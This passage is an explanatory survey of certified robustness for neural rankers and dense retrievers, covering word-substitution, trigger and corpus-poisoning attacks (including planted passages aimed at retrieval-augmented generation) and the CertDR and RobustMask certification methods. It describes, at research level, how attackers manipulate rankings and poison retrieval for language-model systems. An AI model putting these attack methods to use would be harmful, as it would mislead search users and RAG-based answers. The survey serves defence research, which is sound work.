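# Certified robustness guarantees for neural ranking and retrieval models

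## What it means to certify a ranking

Search engines sort documents by how well they match a query, and since about 2019 neural networks have done much of the sorting. A neural ranking model, or ranker, scores how relevant a document is to a query. Small edits to a document can raise its score without making it more useful, and people who gain money or influence from a high position have an incentive to look for such edits. A certificate is a proof, computed for one query or one input, that no attack within a stated limit can change a stated outcome. For a ranking, the outcome is usually a document's place in the list. For example, a certificate might prove that replacing words with synonyms cannot move a document from below tenth place into the top ten.

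### The retrieval pipeline

Running a large network over every document in a collection would take far too long, so most systems work in two stages. A fast first search picks a list of candidates, often 100 or 1,000, and the ranker reorders only those. The traditional first search is BM25, a formula that scores documents higher for containing the query's words and gives rare words more weight.

Many rankers are cross-encoders. The network takes in the query and the document as one joined text, so every word of the query can affect how it processes every word of the document. It outputs a single score, which a final step usually maps to a value between 0 and 1. The standard base for such a ranker is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

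A dense retriever converts the query and each passage into vectors separately, measures their similarity by the inner product $\text{sim}(q,p) = E_q(q)^\top E_p(p)$, and returns the passages with the highest values. Since a passage's vector does not depend on the query, the operator can compute it once and store it, which makes dense retrieval fast enough to search a whole collection. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system gives the top few passages to a language model as evidence for its answer. Large language models are also increasingly replacing BERT-type networks inside the retrievers (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*).

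Most of the experiments use MS MARCO, a benchmark built from queries to Microsoft's Bing, with one collection of 3.2 million web documents (1,129 words on average) and another of 8.8 million short passages (58 words on average). TREC Deep Learning 2019 uses the same collections with a few dozen queries, for which human assessors graded many more results. Researchers measure ranking quality with two metrics, MRR@10 and nDCG@10. MRR@10 is the average, over all queries, of one divided by the position of the first relevant result, or zero if none of the first ten results is relevant. nDCG@10 adds up the relevance grades of the first ten results, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides the sum by the total for the best possible order. Neither metric accounts for attacks, but researchers report them to show how much a defense reduces ordinary search quality.

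### Three ways to attack a ranking

A word substitution attack raises a document's rank by replacing some of its words, typically with synonyms. The standard example is *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), in which the attacker cannot look inside the ranker and sees only the order of its results. The attacker trains a substitute model on these rankings and uses its gradients (how steeply its score changes with each word) to find the words that matter most. The attacker then tries synonyms for these words one at a time, keeping a swap only if the real ranker moves the document up.

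On 200 MS MARCO queries, with nine target documents per query from positions 11 to 100, PRADA raised the rank of 96.7% of the long documents while changing 4.0% of their words, and of 91.4% of the short passages while changing 7.8%. Any rise counted as a success, even from 57th to 56th place, so these rates do not measure how many documents reached the top ten. Plain keyword stuffing did about as well by this measure, but on the long documents a spam filter at its strictest setting caught 99.4% of the stuffed texts and only 19.2% of PRADA's.

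Trigger attacks add a short string to a passage, usually at the front, and leave the original wording unchanged. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) trained an imitation of the target ranker and used it to search for fluent triggers that fit the passage and raise its score. Nearly 98% of the passages that started between positions 995 and 1,000 rose in the ranking, and nearly 40% reached the top 100. Some later attacks insert whole sentences. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to write these sentences, which worked against cross-encoders, embedding models and rankers built on large language models.

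Instead of editing a passage, an attacker can add a new one to the collection, which takes no special access on Wikipedia or Reddit. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) started from a random passage and used the retriever's gradients to change its tokens (words or pieces of words) step by step until its vector lay close to those of many queries. They counted the attack as successful on a query if at least one planted passage appeared in the first 20 results. Against Contriever, a dense retriever trained without labeled data, a single passage succeeded on 75.2% of MS MARCO test queries. Against ANCE, which is trained on labeled pairs, one passage succeeded on 0% of queries and fifty passages on 11.6%. The planted text was unnatural, hardly worked on other retrievers, and had no effect on BM25.

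Later findings on injection are mixed. Li and colleagues found retrievers built on large language models more resistant to it than BERT-type retrievers. According to *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026), existing attacks become much weaker once a system splits documents into chunks and reranks them, though an attack designed for the whole pipeline does substantially better. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) gives an example of a crude attempt that needs no gradients, in which a page repeats the terms of a scientific question and then adds misleading text.

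### What testing leaves open

Developers can train a ranker on known attacks and measure how often those attacks still work, but a failed attack shows only that one search method found nothing. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) warns that good results on such tests can create "a false sense of security". Its example sentence, "you 've seen them a million times", has 2,951 variants if an attacker may make up to three typos, each hitting a neighboring key. A computer could check all of those. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) considers film reviews in which the attacker may swap any word for a similar one, and reports a median of $10^{31}$ variants, too many to check one by one.

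Training on random samples from a space of that size gives limited protection. In the same work, a normally trained sentiment classifier was 8% accurate on adversarially chosen substitutions, and one trained on randomly altered reviews was 35% accurate. Defenses also tend to protect mainly against the kind of attack they were designed for. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *RobustMask* that protection against character-level edits typically fails against word substitution, and vice versa.

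A certificate guarantees that a property of the ranking holds for every change in a specified set, not just for the attacks someone has tried. This set, called the perturbation budget, might include all ways of swapping words for listed synonyms, or all changes to at most R words. The guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker searches, how much computing power they have, or whether they can see the model's weights. It doesn't cover changes outside the set, even those only slightly beyond it.

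A certificate should also be sound, meaning that the method issues it only when no attack within the budget can succeed. A ranker can still be robust on a query that the method fails to certify, because practical methods compute an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve, and this bound may be far higher than what any attack can actually achieve.

### Certified top-K robustness

The definition that later work on rankers builds on comes from the paper that introduced CertDR, a certificate against synonym swaps: Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*. Take a query $q$ and its candidate list $L_q = [d_1, \dots, d_N]$, in the order that the ranker $f$ gives it. Let $S_d$ be the set of all texts that the attacker can make out of document $d$ within the budget. The ranker is certified top-K robust on this query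 if

$$\text{Rank}_{L_q}\big(f(q,d')\big) > K \quad \text{for all } d \in L_q[K{+}1{:}] \text{ and all } d' \in S_d.$$

A top-K certificate guarantees that no document ranked below position K can enter the top K through any permitted edit. The top K documents stay unedited, so every permitted variant of a lower-ranked document must score below $f(q,d_K)$. For example, if the tenth of 100 candidates scores 0.62, a top-10 certificate must show that no permitted edit can raise any of the 90 documents below it to 0.62 or more. The guarantee then also holds when several owners edit these lower-ranked documents at the same time, because their edits don't change the tenth document's score.

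The property holds for a model on a particular query, so researchers report the certified robust query percentage (CRQ), the share of test queries for which they can prove it.

Wu and colleagues focus on the top of the list because people click there most, citing click-through rates of 36.4% for the first result, 12.5% for the second and 2.2% for the tenth. But their definition does not protect the order within the top K, where click rates also differ widely. The owner of the tenth result can edit it into first place, for perhaps sixteen times the clicks, without violating a top-10 certificate. Wu and colleagues list protecting this order as future work.

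They also assume that nobody attacks the documents already in the top K, on the ground that such documents need no promotion. But an attacker might want to demote one, and need not own the page if anyone can edit it. Bigdeli and colleagues note that the short triggers used in an earlier attack can push a document down as dramatically as up. Demoting a document can also let another one in. If $f(q,d_K)$ falls from 0.62 to 0.40, the score needed to enter the top K falls too, and a document that no permitted edit could have raised into the top K may now enter it unedited.

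The fixed candidate list is probably the definition's most consequential limitation. A page ranked 4,000th by BM25 is not in $L_q$, so the definition does not cover the case where its owner edits it until it passes the first search. It also does not cover a newly written passage, which has no original and therefore no set $S_d$. Guarantees against added passages need a different measure of the attack. RobustRAG, for example, counts the malicious passages among those retrieved.

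### Pushing intervals through the network

Nobody can check $10^{31}$ texts one by one, so a proof needs a shortcut. The first one researchers tried on word substitutions was interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. In the version by Jia and colleagues, each word starts out as a vector. For each coordinate of that vector, the method records the smallest and largest values among the word and its permitted substitutes. These pairs form a box that contains every choice the attacker has at that position. The method then computes the smallest and largest values that each unit in the next layer could take, given the ranges before it, and so on to the output. If even the worst end of the output range gives the correct answer, the input is certified.

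The method takes little compute, but it ignores how values depend on one another. If two units always have the same value, between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0. Interval arithmetic uses only the two ranges, so it puts the difference anywhere from −1 to 1. This looseness accumulates from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues limited it by training their networks to have small intervals, and reached 75% accuracy against all permitted substitutions on film reviews, but their networks were shallow.

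IBP gave no usable result on BERT in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), because the interval grows exponentially with depth, and BERT-base has twelve layers. The bound in such a case is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative, such as "the score is at most 1". IBP also needs one vector per word to draw its box around, but BERT splits many words into pieces, and a synonym may have a different number of pieces. Some verifiers are designed for transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, but *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) notes that they too are restricted in the number and size of layers they can handle.

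### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the difficulty of analyzing a deep network by using only the model's outputs. It replaces the model with its average output over random changes to the input, and proves a robustness guarantee for that average.

Suppose a classifier answers yes or no to a text, and each text has ten equally likely random copies, each with some words altered. The smoothed classifier runs the original classifier on all ten copies and returns the majority answer. For text A, eight of the ten copies get a yes, an average of 0.8. An attacker now changes A into B. Because A and B are so alike, eight of B's ten copies are identical to copies of A. The classifier must give the same answers on these shared copies as it did before.

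In the attacker's best case, the two copies that B lacks were both classified as yes, and its two new ones are both classified as no. Six of the eight shared copies are still yeses, so B's average is at least 0.6 and the majority is still yes. This holds for every classifier that gives A an average of 0.8. If A's average were 0.6, B's could be 0.4, and there would be no certificate. In general, if two inputs share a fraction $s$ of their random copies, their averages differ by at most $1-s$.

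For continuous inputs, such as images or vectors, the usual random change is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise distributions around two nearby points largely overlap, and the proof yields a certified radius, a distance within which the answer cannot change. For a yes/no classifier whose majority answer has probability $p$, the formula that Zhang and colleagues quote reduces to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is about 0.64.

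Words have no such distance between them. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, carried the idea over to synonym swaps by giving each word $x$ a perturbation set $P_x$ of related words. A random copy of a text replaces every word, independently, with a random member of its set. If the attacker swaps $x$ for a synonym $x'$, the copies still overlap to the extent that $P_x$ and $P_{x'}$ do. Write $q_x$ for the smallest such overlap over all synonyms of $x$, as a fraction of the set's size. The overlaps multiply across words, so an attacker who changes up to $R$ words can shift the average by at most

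$$q_X = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{R} q_{x_{i_j}},$$

where the product runs over the $R$ words with the smallest overlaps. For a yes/no question the certificate holds when the average for the correct answer, minus $q_X$, is still above one half.

The product falls quickly as more words are swapped. With an overlap of 0.9 per word, two swaps can shift the average by 0.19, and ten can shift it by 0.65, which is too much. Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word of a film review. In a review of 200 words, the product stays above one half only if the overlaps average more than 0.996. SAFER can reach such high overlaps because of how it builds the perturbation sets. It links each word to its synonyms, to their synonyms, and so on. If the resulting cluster has fewer than 100 words, the whole cluster becomes the perturbation set of each of its members. Two synonyms in a small cluster therefore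 have identical sets, so swapping one for the other doesn't shift the average, and neither does a word without synonyms.

The limit of 100 is a compromise. On a small convolutional network, certified accuracy (the share of reviews that the smoothed classifier provably gets right under every permitted swap) was 65.6% with a limit of 20, 81.2% with 100, and 65.1% with 1,000. It fell at 1,000 because the random copies differed so much from the original that accuracy dropped to 67.5% even without an attack.

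The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on BERT without modification. Using BERT, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of film reviews, while an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 91% on clean text to 20.1% under a single known attack. They also proved that no one can improve the bound without more information about the model.

A guarantee of this type covers only the smoothed model, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy that model, which needs many runs per input and may be less accurate than the original. A real text also has far too many random copies to run them all, so Ye and colleagues estimate the average from a sample and apply a statistical test at a chosen level, such as 1%. An unlucky sample can therefore produce a false certificate, with a probability no greater than that level.

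## CertDR: a certificate against synonym swaps

In 2022 Wu and colleagues published CertDR, the first certificate for text rankers. It builds on SAFER, which averages a classifier's answers over random synonym swaps. Because a ranker orders a whole list instead of labeling one text at a time, as a classifier does, the proof has to cover every document that might move up.

### Two sets for every word

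CertDR gives each word $w$ two sets of related words, one for the attacker and one for the defender. The attacker's set, called the synonym set $S_w$, contains $w$ and every word the attacker may replace it with. Synonymy is symmetric, so if "cheap" is in the set of "inexpensive", then "inexpensive" is in the set of "cheap". The attacker may replace up to a fraction $\delta$ of a document's $M$ words, each with a single word. Wu and colleagues mainly study $\delta = 1$, where the attacker may replace every word that has a synonym. The attacker cannot change the query.

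The defender uses the perturbation set $T_w$ to make random copies of a document. It consists of the $J$ words nearest to $w$ in the synonym dictionary, with distances taken from GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. As in SAFER, a random copy $R$ swaps each word for a random member of its perturbation set. The smoothed ranker scores a document by the average score of its random copies:

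$$\bar f(q,d) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \Pi_d}\, f(q,R),$$

where $\Pi_d$ is the distribution of the copies and the original ranker's scores $f$ lie between 0 and 1. SAFER lets the copies vote on a label, but an average suits a ranker better because its output is a number. The averages also set the order of the results, so the certificate applies to the smoothed ranker's list and not to the original ranker's.

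These random changes are usually more drastic than an attacker's would be. If a perturbation set has 50 members, including the word itself, the original word remains in only one copy out of 50.

Like SAFER's, the proof depends on how much a swap changes the pool of possible copies. If $v$ stands for any permitted substitute of $w$, the overlap of $w$ is

$$o_w = \min_{v \in S_w} \frac{|T_v \cap T_w|}{|T_w|}.$$

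Suppose "cheap" has a perturbation set of 20 words, of which 19 also belong to the set of "inexpensive" and 18 to the set of "budget". If these are its only synonyms, its overlap is 18/20, or 0.90, because the attacker can choose the more disruptive swap. For a whole document, the overlaps multiply:

$$o_d = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{E} o_{w_{i_j}},$$

where $E = \delta M$ is the number of words the attacker may change, and the product runs over the $E$ words with the smallest overlaps. The notation is a little treacherous. A high $o_w$ is good for the defender, but a high $o_d$ is bad, since $o_d$ is the share of the edited document's copies that the original document could not have produced.

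If a document has ten replaceable words, each with an overlap of 0.95, the product is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so $o_d$ is about 0.40. If each overlap is 0.99 instead, the product is about 0.90 and $o_d$ falls to about 0.10, a quarter of its earlier value. With a hundred replaceable words at an overlap of 0.99, $o_d$ rises to about 0.63.

### The bound and why it holds

The central theorem limits what any permitted edit can achieve:

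$$\max_{d' \in S_d} \bar f(q,d') \le \min\big(\bar f(q,d) + o_d,\ 1\big).$$

Synonym swaps can raise a document's smoothed score by at most $o_d$. If the score is 0.45 and $o_d$ is 0.10, no combination of swaps can raise the score above 0.55. With an $o_d$ of 0.40, the limit is 0.85.

To prove this, Wu and colleagues treat the ranker as a black box and use only its average score on the copies of the unedited document. They then look for the scoring function with that average that would help the attacker most. The real ranker has the same average, so it can't help the attacker more than this worst-case function does.

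The worst function can be found by simple counting. Suppose the original document $d$ and the edited document $d'$ each have 100 equally likely copies, 90 of them in common, so that $o_d = 0.10$. The copies of $d$ have an average score of 0.45, so their scores add up to 45 points. Ten copies belong only to $d'$. Their scores don't affect the average for $d$, so the worst function can give each of them the maximum of 1. Points on the ten copies that belong only to $d$ wouldn't raise the average for $d'$, so the worst function assigns all 45 points to the shared copies. The copies of $d'$ then have 45 + 10 = 55 points, an average of 0.55.

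If the average for $d$ were 0.95 instead, the 90 shared copies could hold only 90 of the 95 points. The edited document would then have 90 + 10 = 100 points, the maximum possible, which is why the theorem caps the bound at 1.

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the same reasoning for classifiers, based on Neyman and Pearson's 1933 lemma. The least robust classifier gives the correct label to texts that are likely copies of the clean input but unlikely copies of the altered one. An attacker on a ranker wants to raise a score, so the worst scoring function instead gives high scores to the texts that the edit makes more likely.

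The formal proof replaces the counting with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which works like a price on every point the function spends on copies of $d$. Writing $p$ for $\bar f(q,d)$, the attacker's best result is at most

$$\lambda p + o_d + (1 - o_d)\max(1-\lambda,\,0)$$

for every $\lambda \ge 0$, and the defender may choose the $\lambda$ that makes this smallest. The expression consists of two straight lines that meet at $\lambda = 1$, and it rises from there on. Its minimum is therefore at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals 1, or at $\lambda = 1$, where it equals $p + o_d$.

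The fewer copies $d$ and $d'$ have in common, the more their average scores can differ under the worst function. The attacker's best edit in this calculation is therefore to swap the words with the smallest overlaps, each for its least overlapping synonym. The bound for that edit holds for all allowed edits, so there is no need to check every possible text. Wu and colleagues also prove that no better bound follows from the average score alone.

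The theorem requires a word and its synonyms to have perturbation sets of the same size. Suppose $T_w$ has five words, and the set $T_v$ of a synonym $v$ has the same five plus five more. The formula then gives an overlap of 1 and allows no rise in the average score. But a ranker might score 0 on copies with one of the first five words and 1 on copies with one of the others. Swapping $w$ for $v$ would then raise the average from 0 to 0.5, so the certificate would be unsound.

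The cluster rule of Ye and colleagues meets the condition because synonyms in a cluster of fewer than 100 words all have the whole cluster as their perturbation set, while synonyms in a cluster of 100 or more each have exactly 100 words from it. Using each word's own synonym list as its perturbation set would break the condition, since the lists differ in length.

### From one document to a ranked list

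To certify a query, the defender must show that no edited version of a document below position $K$ can reach the smoothed score of the document at $K$. The theorem replaces all the edited versions of a document $d$ with a single number, $\bar f(q,d) + o_d$. To avoid going through the documents one by one, Wu and colleagues use the fact that the list is already in order. No document below position $K$ has a higher smoothed score than the one at $K+1$, and none has a higher $o_d$ than the largest, $o_{\max}$. If $s_K$ is the smoothed score at position $K$, adding these two worst cases together gives the test:

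$$s_K - s_{K+1} > o_{\max}.$$

The score gap between positions $K$ and $K+1$ must exceed the largest $o_d$ of any document below the cut-off. If the tenth document scores 0.62 and the eleventh 0.45, the gap is 0.17, so the query passes if the largest $o_d$ is 0.10 and fails if it is 0.40.

The last step of this derivation makes the test stricter than necessary, because the highest score and the largest $o_d$ may belong to different documents. Suppose the eleventh document scores 0.45 and has an $o_d$ of 0.10, while the eightieth scores 0.02 and has an $o_d$ of 0.40. Edits could raise the eleventh to at most 0.55 and the eightieth to at most 0.42, so neither could reach 0.62. The test still fails, because it compares the gap of 0.17 with 0.40. Checking every document against its own bound would avoid such failures, but it would require a reliable estimate of the smoothed score for each document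 below the cut-off, whereas the simpler test needs only two scores.

Ranking is easier to certify than classification in one respect. Ye and colleagues require the gap between the two leading labels to exceed twice their bound, because one edit can both lower the right label's score and raise the wrong one's. In CertDR, only the challenger's text changes and the document at position $K$ keeps its score, so the gap only has to exceed the bound itself. This assumes that nobody edits the top $K$ documents. If an attacker could also rewrite the document at position $K$, its score might fall by as much as its own $o_d$, and the test would have to subtract that as well.

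As in SAFER, the averages are estimates from a sample. Wu and colleagues use 1,000 copies for each of the two scores and issue a certificate only if the gap is large enough to allow for sampling error at 95% confidence.

### Training on noised documents

The proof holds for any ranker, regardless of its training, but a smoothed ranker is useful only if it also puts relevant documents first. Smoothing can hurt an ordinary ranker's results because the ranker wasn't trained on texts in which randomly chosen related words replace almost every original word. On MS MARCO documents, smoothing an ordinary BERT ranker roughly halved its MRR@10, from 0.4428 to 0.2259.

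CertDR therefore trains the ranker on noised documents. Each training example consists of a query, a relevant document and an irrelevant one. The method makes a random copy of both documents, using the same perturbation sets as the smoothed ranker, and minimizes

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - f(q,d^{+}_{\text{noised}}) + f(q,d^{-}_{\text{noised}})\big).$$

This loss trains the ranker to score the relevant copy as far above the irrelevant copy as possible. With this training, the smoothed ranker reached an MRR@10 of 0.3635, which recovers much of the drop but is still 18% below the original ranker. The lower ranking quality affects every query, including those without an attacker or a certificate.

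Later measurements all show that CertDR lowers ranking accuracy, but by different amounts. In *RobustMask*, Liu and colleagues applied CertDR to a BERT ranker on MS MARCO passages, and MRR@10 fell from 0.343 to 0.319, or 7%. On the TREC Deep Learning 2019 queries it fell from 0.857 to 0.774, or about 10%. Without noised training the passage result was 0.195, barely above the 0.187 of plain BM25. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the CertDR paper, reports a larger drop for BERT on passages, from 0.3831 to 0.3202, or 16%. For ConvKNRM, an older neural ranker, CertDR lowered MRR@10 from 0.2461 to 0.1816, slightly worse than BM25. The spread is not surprising, because the papers use different base rankers and probably differ in other training details too.

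Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. An ordinary reranker runs the network 100 times to score 100 candidates. Scoring 1,000 copies of each candidate would take 100,000 runs per query. An operator could use fewer copies to produce the ranking, but the scores would be noisier.

### How many queries pass

Wu and colleagues tested the certificate on 200 random queries from each of the two MS MARCO collections, with 100 candidates per query. They compared three rankers: BM25, BERT, and Duet, a neural ranker that predates large-scale pre-training. The table shows the certified robust query percentage (CRQ) for different values of $K$, where each query accounts for half a percentage point.

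| CRQ (%) | K=1 | K=2 | K=3 | K=4 | K=5 | K=10 | K=20 | K=30 | K=40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, passages | 14.0 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Duet, passages | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BM25, passages | 12.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| BERT, documents | 15.5 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duet, documents | 9.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
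| BM25, documents | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

BERT does best at the cut-offs that matter most, but CertDR still certified few of its queries. On passages, CertDR certified 28 of the 200 queries at $K=1$, 19 at $K=10$, and none at $K=40$ or above. On documents, it certified only six queries at $K=10$. By comparison, SAFER certified most film reviews with the same kind of proof.

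Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the harder task, because a ranker has to model how a query relates to a document and the guarantee has to hold for a whole list. The test also contributes to the difference, because all scores lie between 0 and 1 and the gaps between neighbors in a list therefore add up to at most 1. If the largest $o_d$ for a query is 0.10, fewer than ten of the 99 possible cut-offs can have a gap that exceeds it. If it is 0.20, at most four can. A classifier can give one label a score near 1 on most texts, but sorting puts documents with similar scores next to each other, and the test requires a wide gap between two neighbors.

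This also helps explain why CRQ for BERT on passages doubles in the table from 7.5% at $K=4$ to 15.0% at $K=5$, even though CRQ mostly falls as $K$ grows. A top-5 certificate doesn't imply a top-4 certificate. If the fourth and fifth documents have similar scores and the sixth scores far lower, edits may lift the fifth into the top four even though nothing below it can enter the top five. It is less clear why so many of the sampled queries have a wide score gap after the fifth result.

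Differences in certified robustness between rankers on the same collection come almost entirely from the score gaps, because $o_d$ depends only on a document's words and their perturbation sets and hardly differs between rankers that score the same candidates. The score gaps depend partly on how a ranker's raw output is converted to the range from 0 to 1. A steeper conversion leaves the original ranker's order unchanged but can widen the gaps between smoothed scores. This matters particularly for BM25, whose raw scores can exceed 1. According to Wu and colleagues, the results indicate that BERT is more certifiably robust, perhaps thanks to its pre-training, but the conversion may also contribute to the difference.

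BM25 also shows that a missing certificate is weak evidence of vulnerability. A one-for-one swap doesn't change a document's length, so it can raise the BM25 score only by bringing in a word from the query. An operator could therefore calculate the exact highest score an attacker could reach against ordinary BM25, without sampling, by trying only the swaps that introduce a query word. CertDR treats every ranker as a black box, so it doesn't use this property, and on passages it certifies BM25 for only 2.5% of queries at $K=10$.

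### PRADA against certified queries

Wu and colleagues compared CertDR with data augmentation, a defense that adds two randomly altered versions of each document to the training data but offers no proof. They attacked BERT with PRADA, a synonym attack in which any rise in rank counts as a success. On MS MARCO documents, PRADA succeeded in 96.7% of attempts with no defense, 57.0% with data augmentation and 40.0% with CertDR. On passages, the rates were 91.4%, 64.6% and 57.4%.

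The CertDR figures cover only queries that received a certificate, while the other figures cover all queries. The document experiments used $K=10$, at which CertDR certified six of the 200 queries. PRADA attacks nine documents per query, so the 40.0% is probably based on about 54 attempts. The passage experiments used $K=5$, at which CertDR certified 30 queries, or about 270 attempts. The selection also favors CertDR, because each certified query has an unusually wide gap between two neighboring results. The comparison with data augmentation therefore can't show which defense protects an average query better.

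PRADA's 40% success rate on certified queries is compatible with the certificates because the two measure different things. A top-10 certificate guarantees that lower documents stay out of the top ten, while PRADA's success rate also counts small moves further down the list. These moves are easy because scores there can be close together. If the eleventh document scores 0.45 and the hundredth scores 0, the average gap between neighbors is only about 0.005, so a tiny increase can move a document past several others. With $K=5$, a passage could climb from fifteenth place to sixth without violating the certificate. A direct check of the guarantee would count how many attacked documents entered the top $K$ on certified queries. If the certificates are sound, that count is zero, apart from the occasional false certificate due to an unlucky sample.

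In their 2023 paper on adversarial training, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 passage queries, again attacking nine passages per query. The synonym attack succeeded against CertDR in 56.9% of attempts on certified queries, close to the original figure. Against plain adversarial training, in which the ranker learns from attacked documents, it succeeded in 55.1% of attempts on all queries. This defense reduced MRR@10 much less than CertDR did, to 0.3743. The paper's own method also penalizes the ranker during training whenever an attack changes the order of the list. The attack's success rate against this method was between 36.1% and 41.2%, depending on the variant, and the method ranked clean results slightly better than the undefended BERT.

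Their figures for search quality under attack are less favorable to CertDR. With nine passages per query under attack, the undefended BERT ranker still had an MRR@10 of 0.3225, while the smoothed ranker had 0.3202 without any attack and 0.3026 with one. By this measure, the defense lowered search quality more than the attack did. However, MRR depends only on the position of the first relevant passage, so it doesn't change when a fraudulent page reaches third place below a relevant one, which may be what an operator wants to prevent.

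The comparison also favors the adversarially trained rankers, because they were tested on the same kind of attack they were trained on. CertDR's guarantee covers every attack that stays within the synonym list, including new ones, and success rates don't measure this advantage. But the guarantee applies only to the queries CertDR certifies. At least 85% of passage queries are uncertified at every cut-off in the table, and for these the operator accepts the drawbacks of smoothing without getting a proof.

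### The known synonym list

The certificate assumes that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker may use. Wu and colleagues build the perturbation sets from the attack's synonym sets, and the overlap $o_w$ is a minimum over those synonyms, so it doesn't cover a word from outside the list. In the worst case, the new word's perturbation set has nothing in common with the original word's, and the overlap is 0. Because overlaps multiply, a single such word makes the product 0 and $o_d$ equal to 1, which makes the bound vacuous however well the other words overlap.

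Real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to a particular synonym list. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, call it unrealistic to assume this limit for text classifiers and point to existing attacks that violate it. Some use tables with up to 50 synonyms for a word, some use BERT to generate substitutes that fit the sentence, and others misspell words, as in "fo0tba1l". Liu and colleagues make the same objection to CertDR in *RobustMask*.

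Even synonym lists made in nearly the same way can differ. SAFER and PRADA both choose synonyms using word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and move antonyms apart. Ye and colleagues set the minimum cosine similarity between synonyms at 0.8 in SAFER, while Wu and colleagues set it at 0.5 in PRADA. A defender who used SAFER's threshold would have no guarantee against many of the swaps that PRADA makes.

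In CertDR's defense, every certificate needs a stated budget, and a synonym list is at least a precise one. The defender only has to choose a list broad enough to contain the swaps that matter, without knowing which list the attacker uses. An attacker who wants to preserve a page's meaning has a limited choice of words, and the vectors behind the common lists are public. But a broader list weakens the bound. As more pairs of words count as synonyms, the clusters merge and grow. Once a cluster is larger than the limit on perturbation sets, its members no longer all share one set, so overlaps drop below 1. Each word also gains more synonyms, and $o_w$ depends on the one that overlaps least.

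Ye and colleagues suggest covering words outside the list by adding a general "unknown word" symbol to every word's synonym set, an approach they call naive. Under their own cluster rule, this symbol would connect every word to every other, so the entire vocabulary would form one cluster. The small closed clusters, in which a swap has no effect on the average, would disappear. RobustMask avoids the list by hiding words at random instead of replacing them with synonyms.

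## RobustMask: a certificate against any change to a few words

Liu and colleagues published RobustMask in December 2025. Unlike CertDR, by Wu and colleagues, it doesn't assume a known list of synonyms. The attacker can replace a limited number of words with anything, such as a synonym, a misspelling, a word from the query or random letters.

The defense makes many copies of a document, hides a random selection of words in each, and averages the copies' scores. An altered word can affect a copy's score only if it is visible in that copy. If the attacker changes few words and the defense hides many, a large share of the copies show none of the attacker's words.

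### How the masked ranker works

For each copy, RobustMask keeps $k$ of the document's $T$ words, chosen at random, and replaces the others with a mask symbol, the placeholder for missing words in BERT's original training. The placeholders keep their places in the text. With three of six words kept, "boil the eggs for ten minutes" might become "boil _ eggs _ _ minutes". The smoothed score is the average over all choices $H$ of the words to keep,

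$$g(q,x) = \mathbb{E}_{H}\, f\big(q, M(x,H)\big),$$

where $M(x,H)$ is the masked copy and $f$ is the original ranker.

BERT was pretrained to predict the words behind such placeholders, so its training already covers text with gaps. Liu and colleagues also fine-tune it on masked documents. Their ranker, PairLM, takes the query with each of two documents separately and learns to pick the more relevant one. At search time it scores each document individually, so an operator can sort the list by score.

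### The masking bound

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) protected image classifiers by hiding most of the pixels at random. RobustMask's proof applies the same argument to words, almost unchanged.

There are $\binom{T}{k}$ ways to keep $k$ of $T$ words. If the attacker alters $R$ words, $\binom{T-R}{k}$ of these choices keep only unaltered words. In those copies the original and the edited document look exactly alike, so the ranker gives them the same score. About the other copies the defender knows nothing, and in the worst case their scores go from 0 to 1. The smoothed score can therefore rise by at most the share of copies that show an altered word:

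$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{T-R}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}.$$

A five-word text with two words kept has ten possible copies. Any given word is visible in four of them, so changing one word can raise the score by at most 0.4. This bound holds whatever the new word is, so no synonym list is needed. Like CertDR's proof, it requires scores between 0 and 1.

In an average MS MARCO passage of 58 words, hiding about 90%, 60% or 30% leaves 6, 23 or 41 visible, with these values of $\Delta$:

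| Words kept, of 58 | 1 altered | 2 altered | 3 altered | 6 altered | 17 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 23 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 41 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

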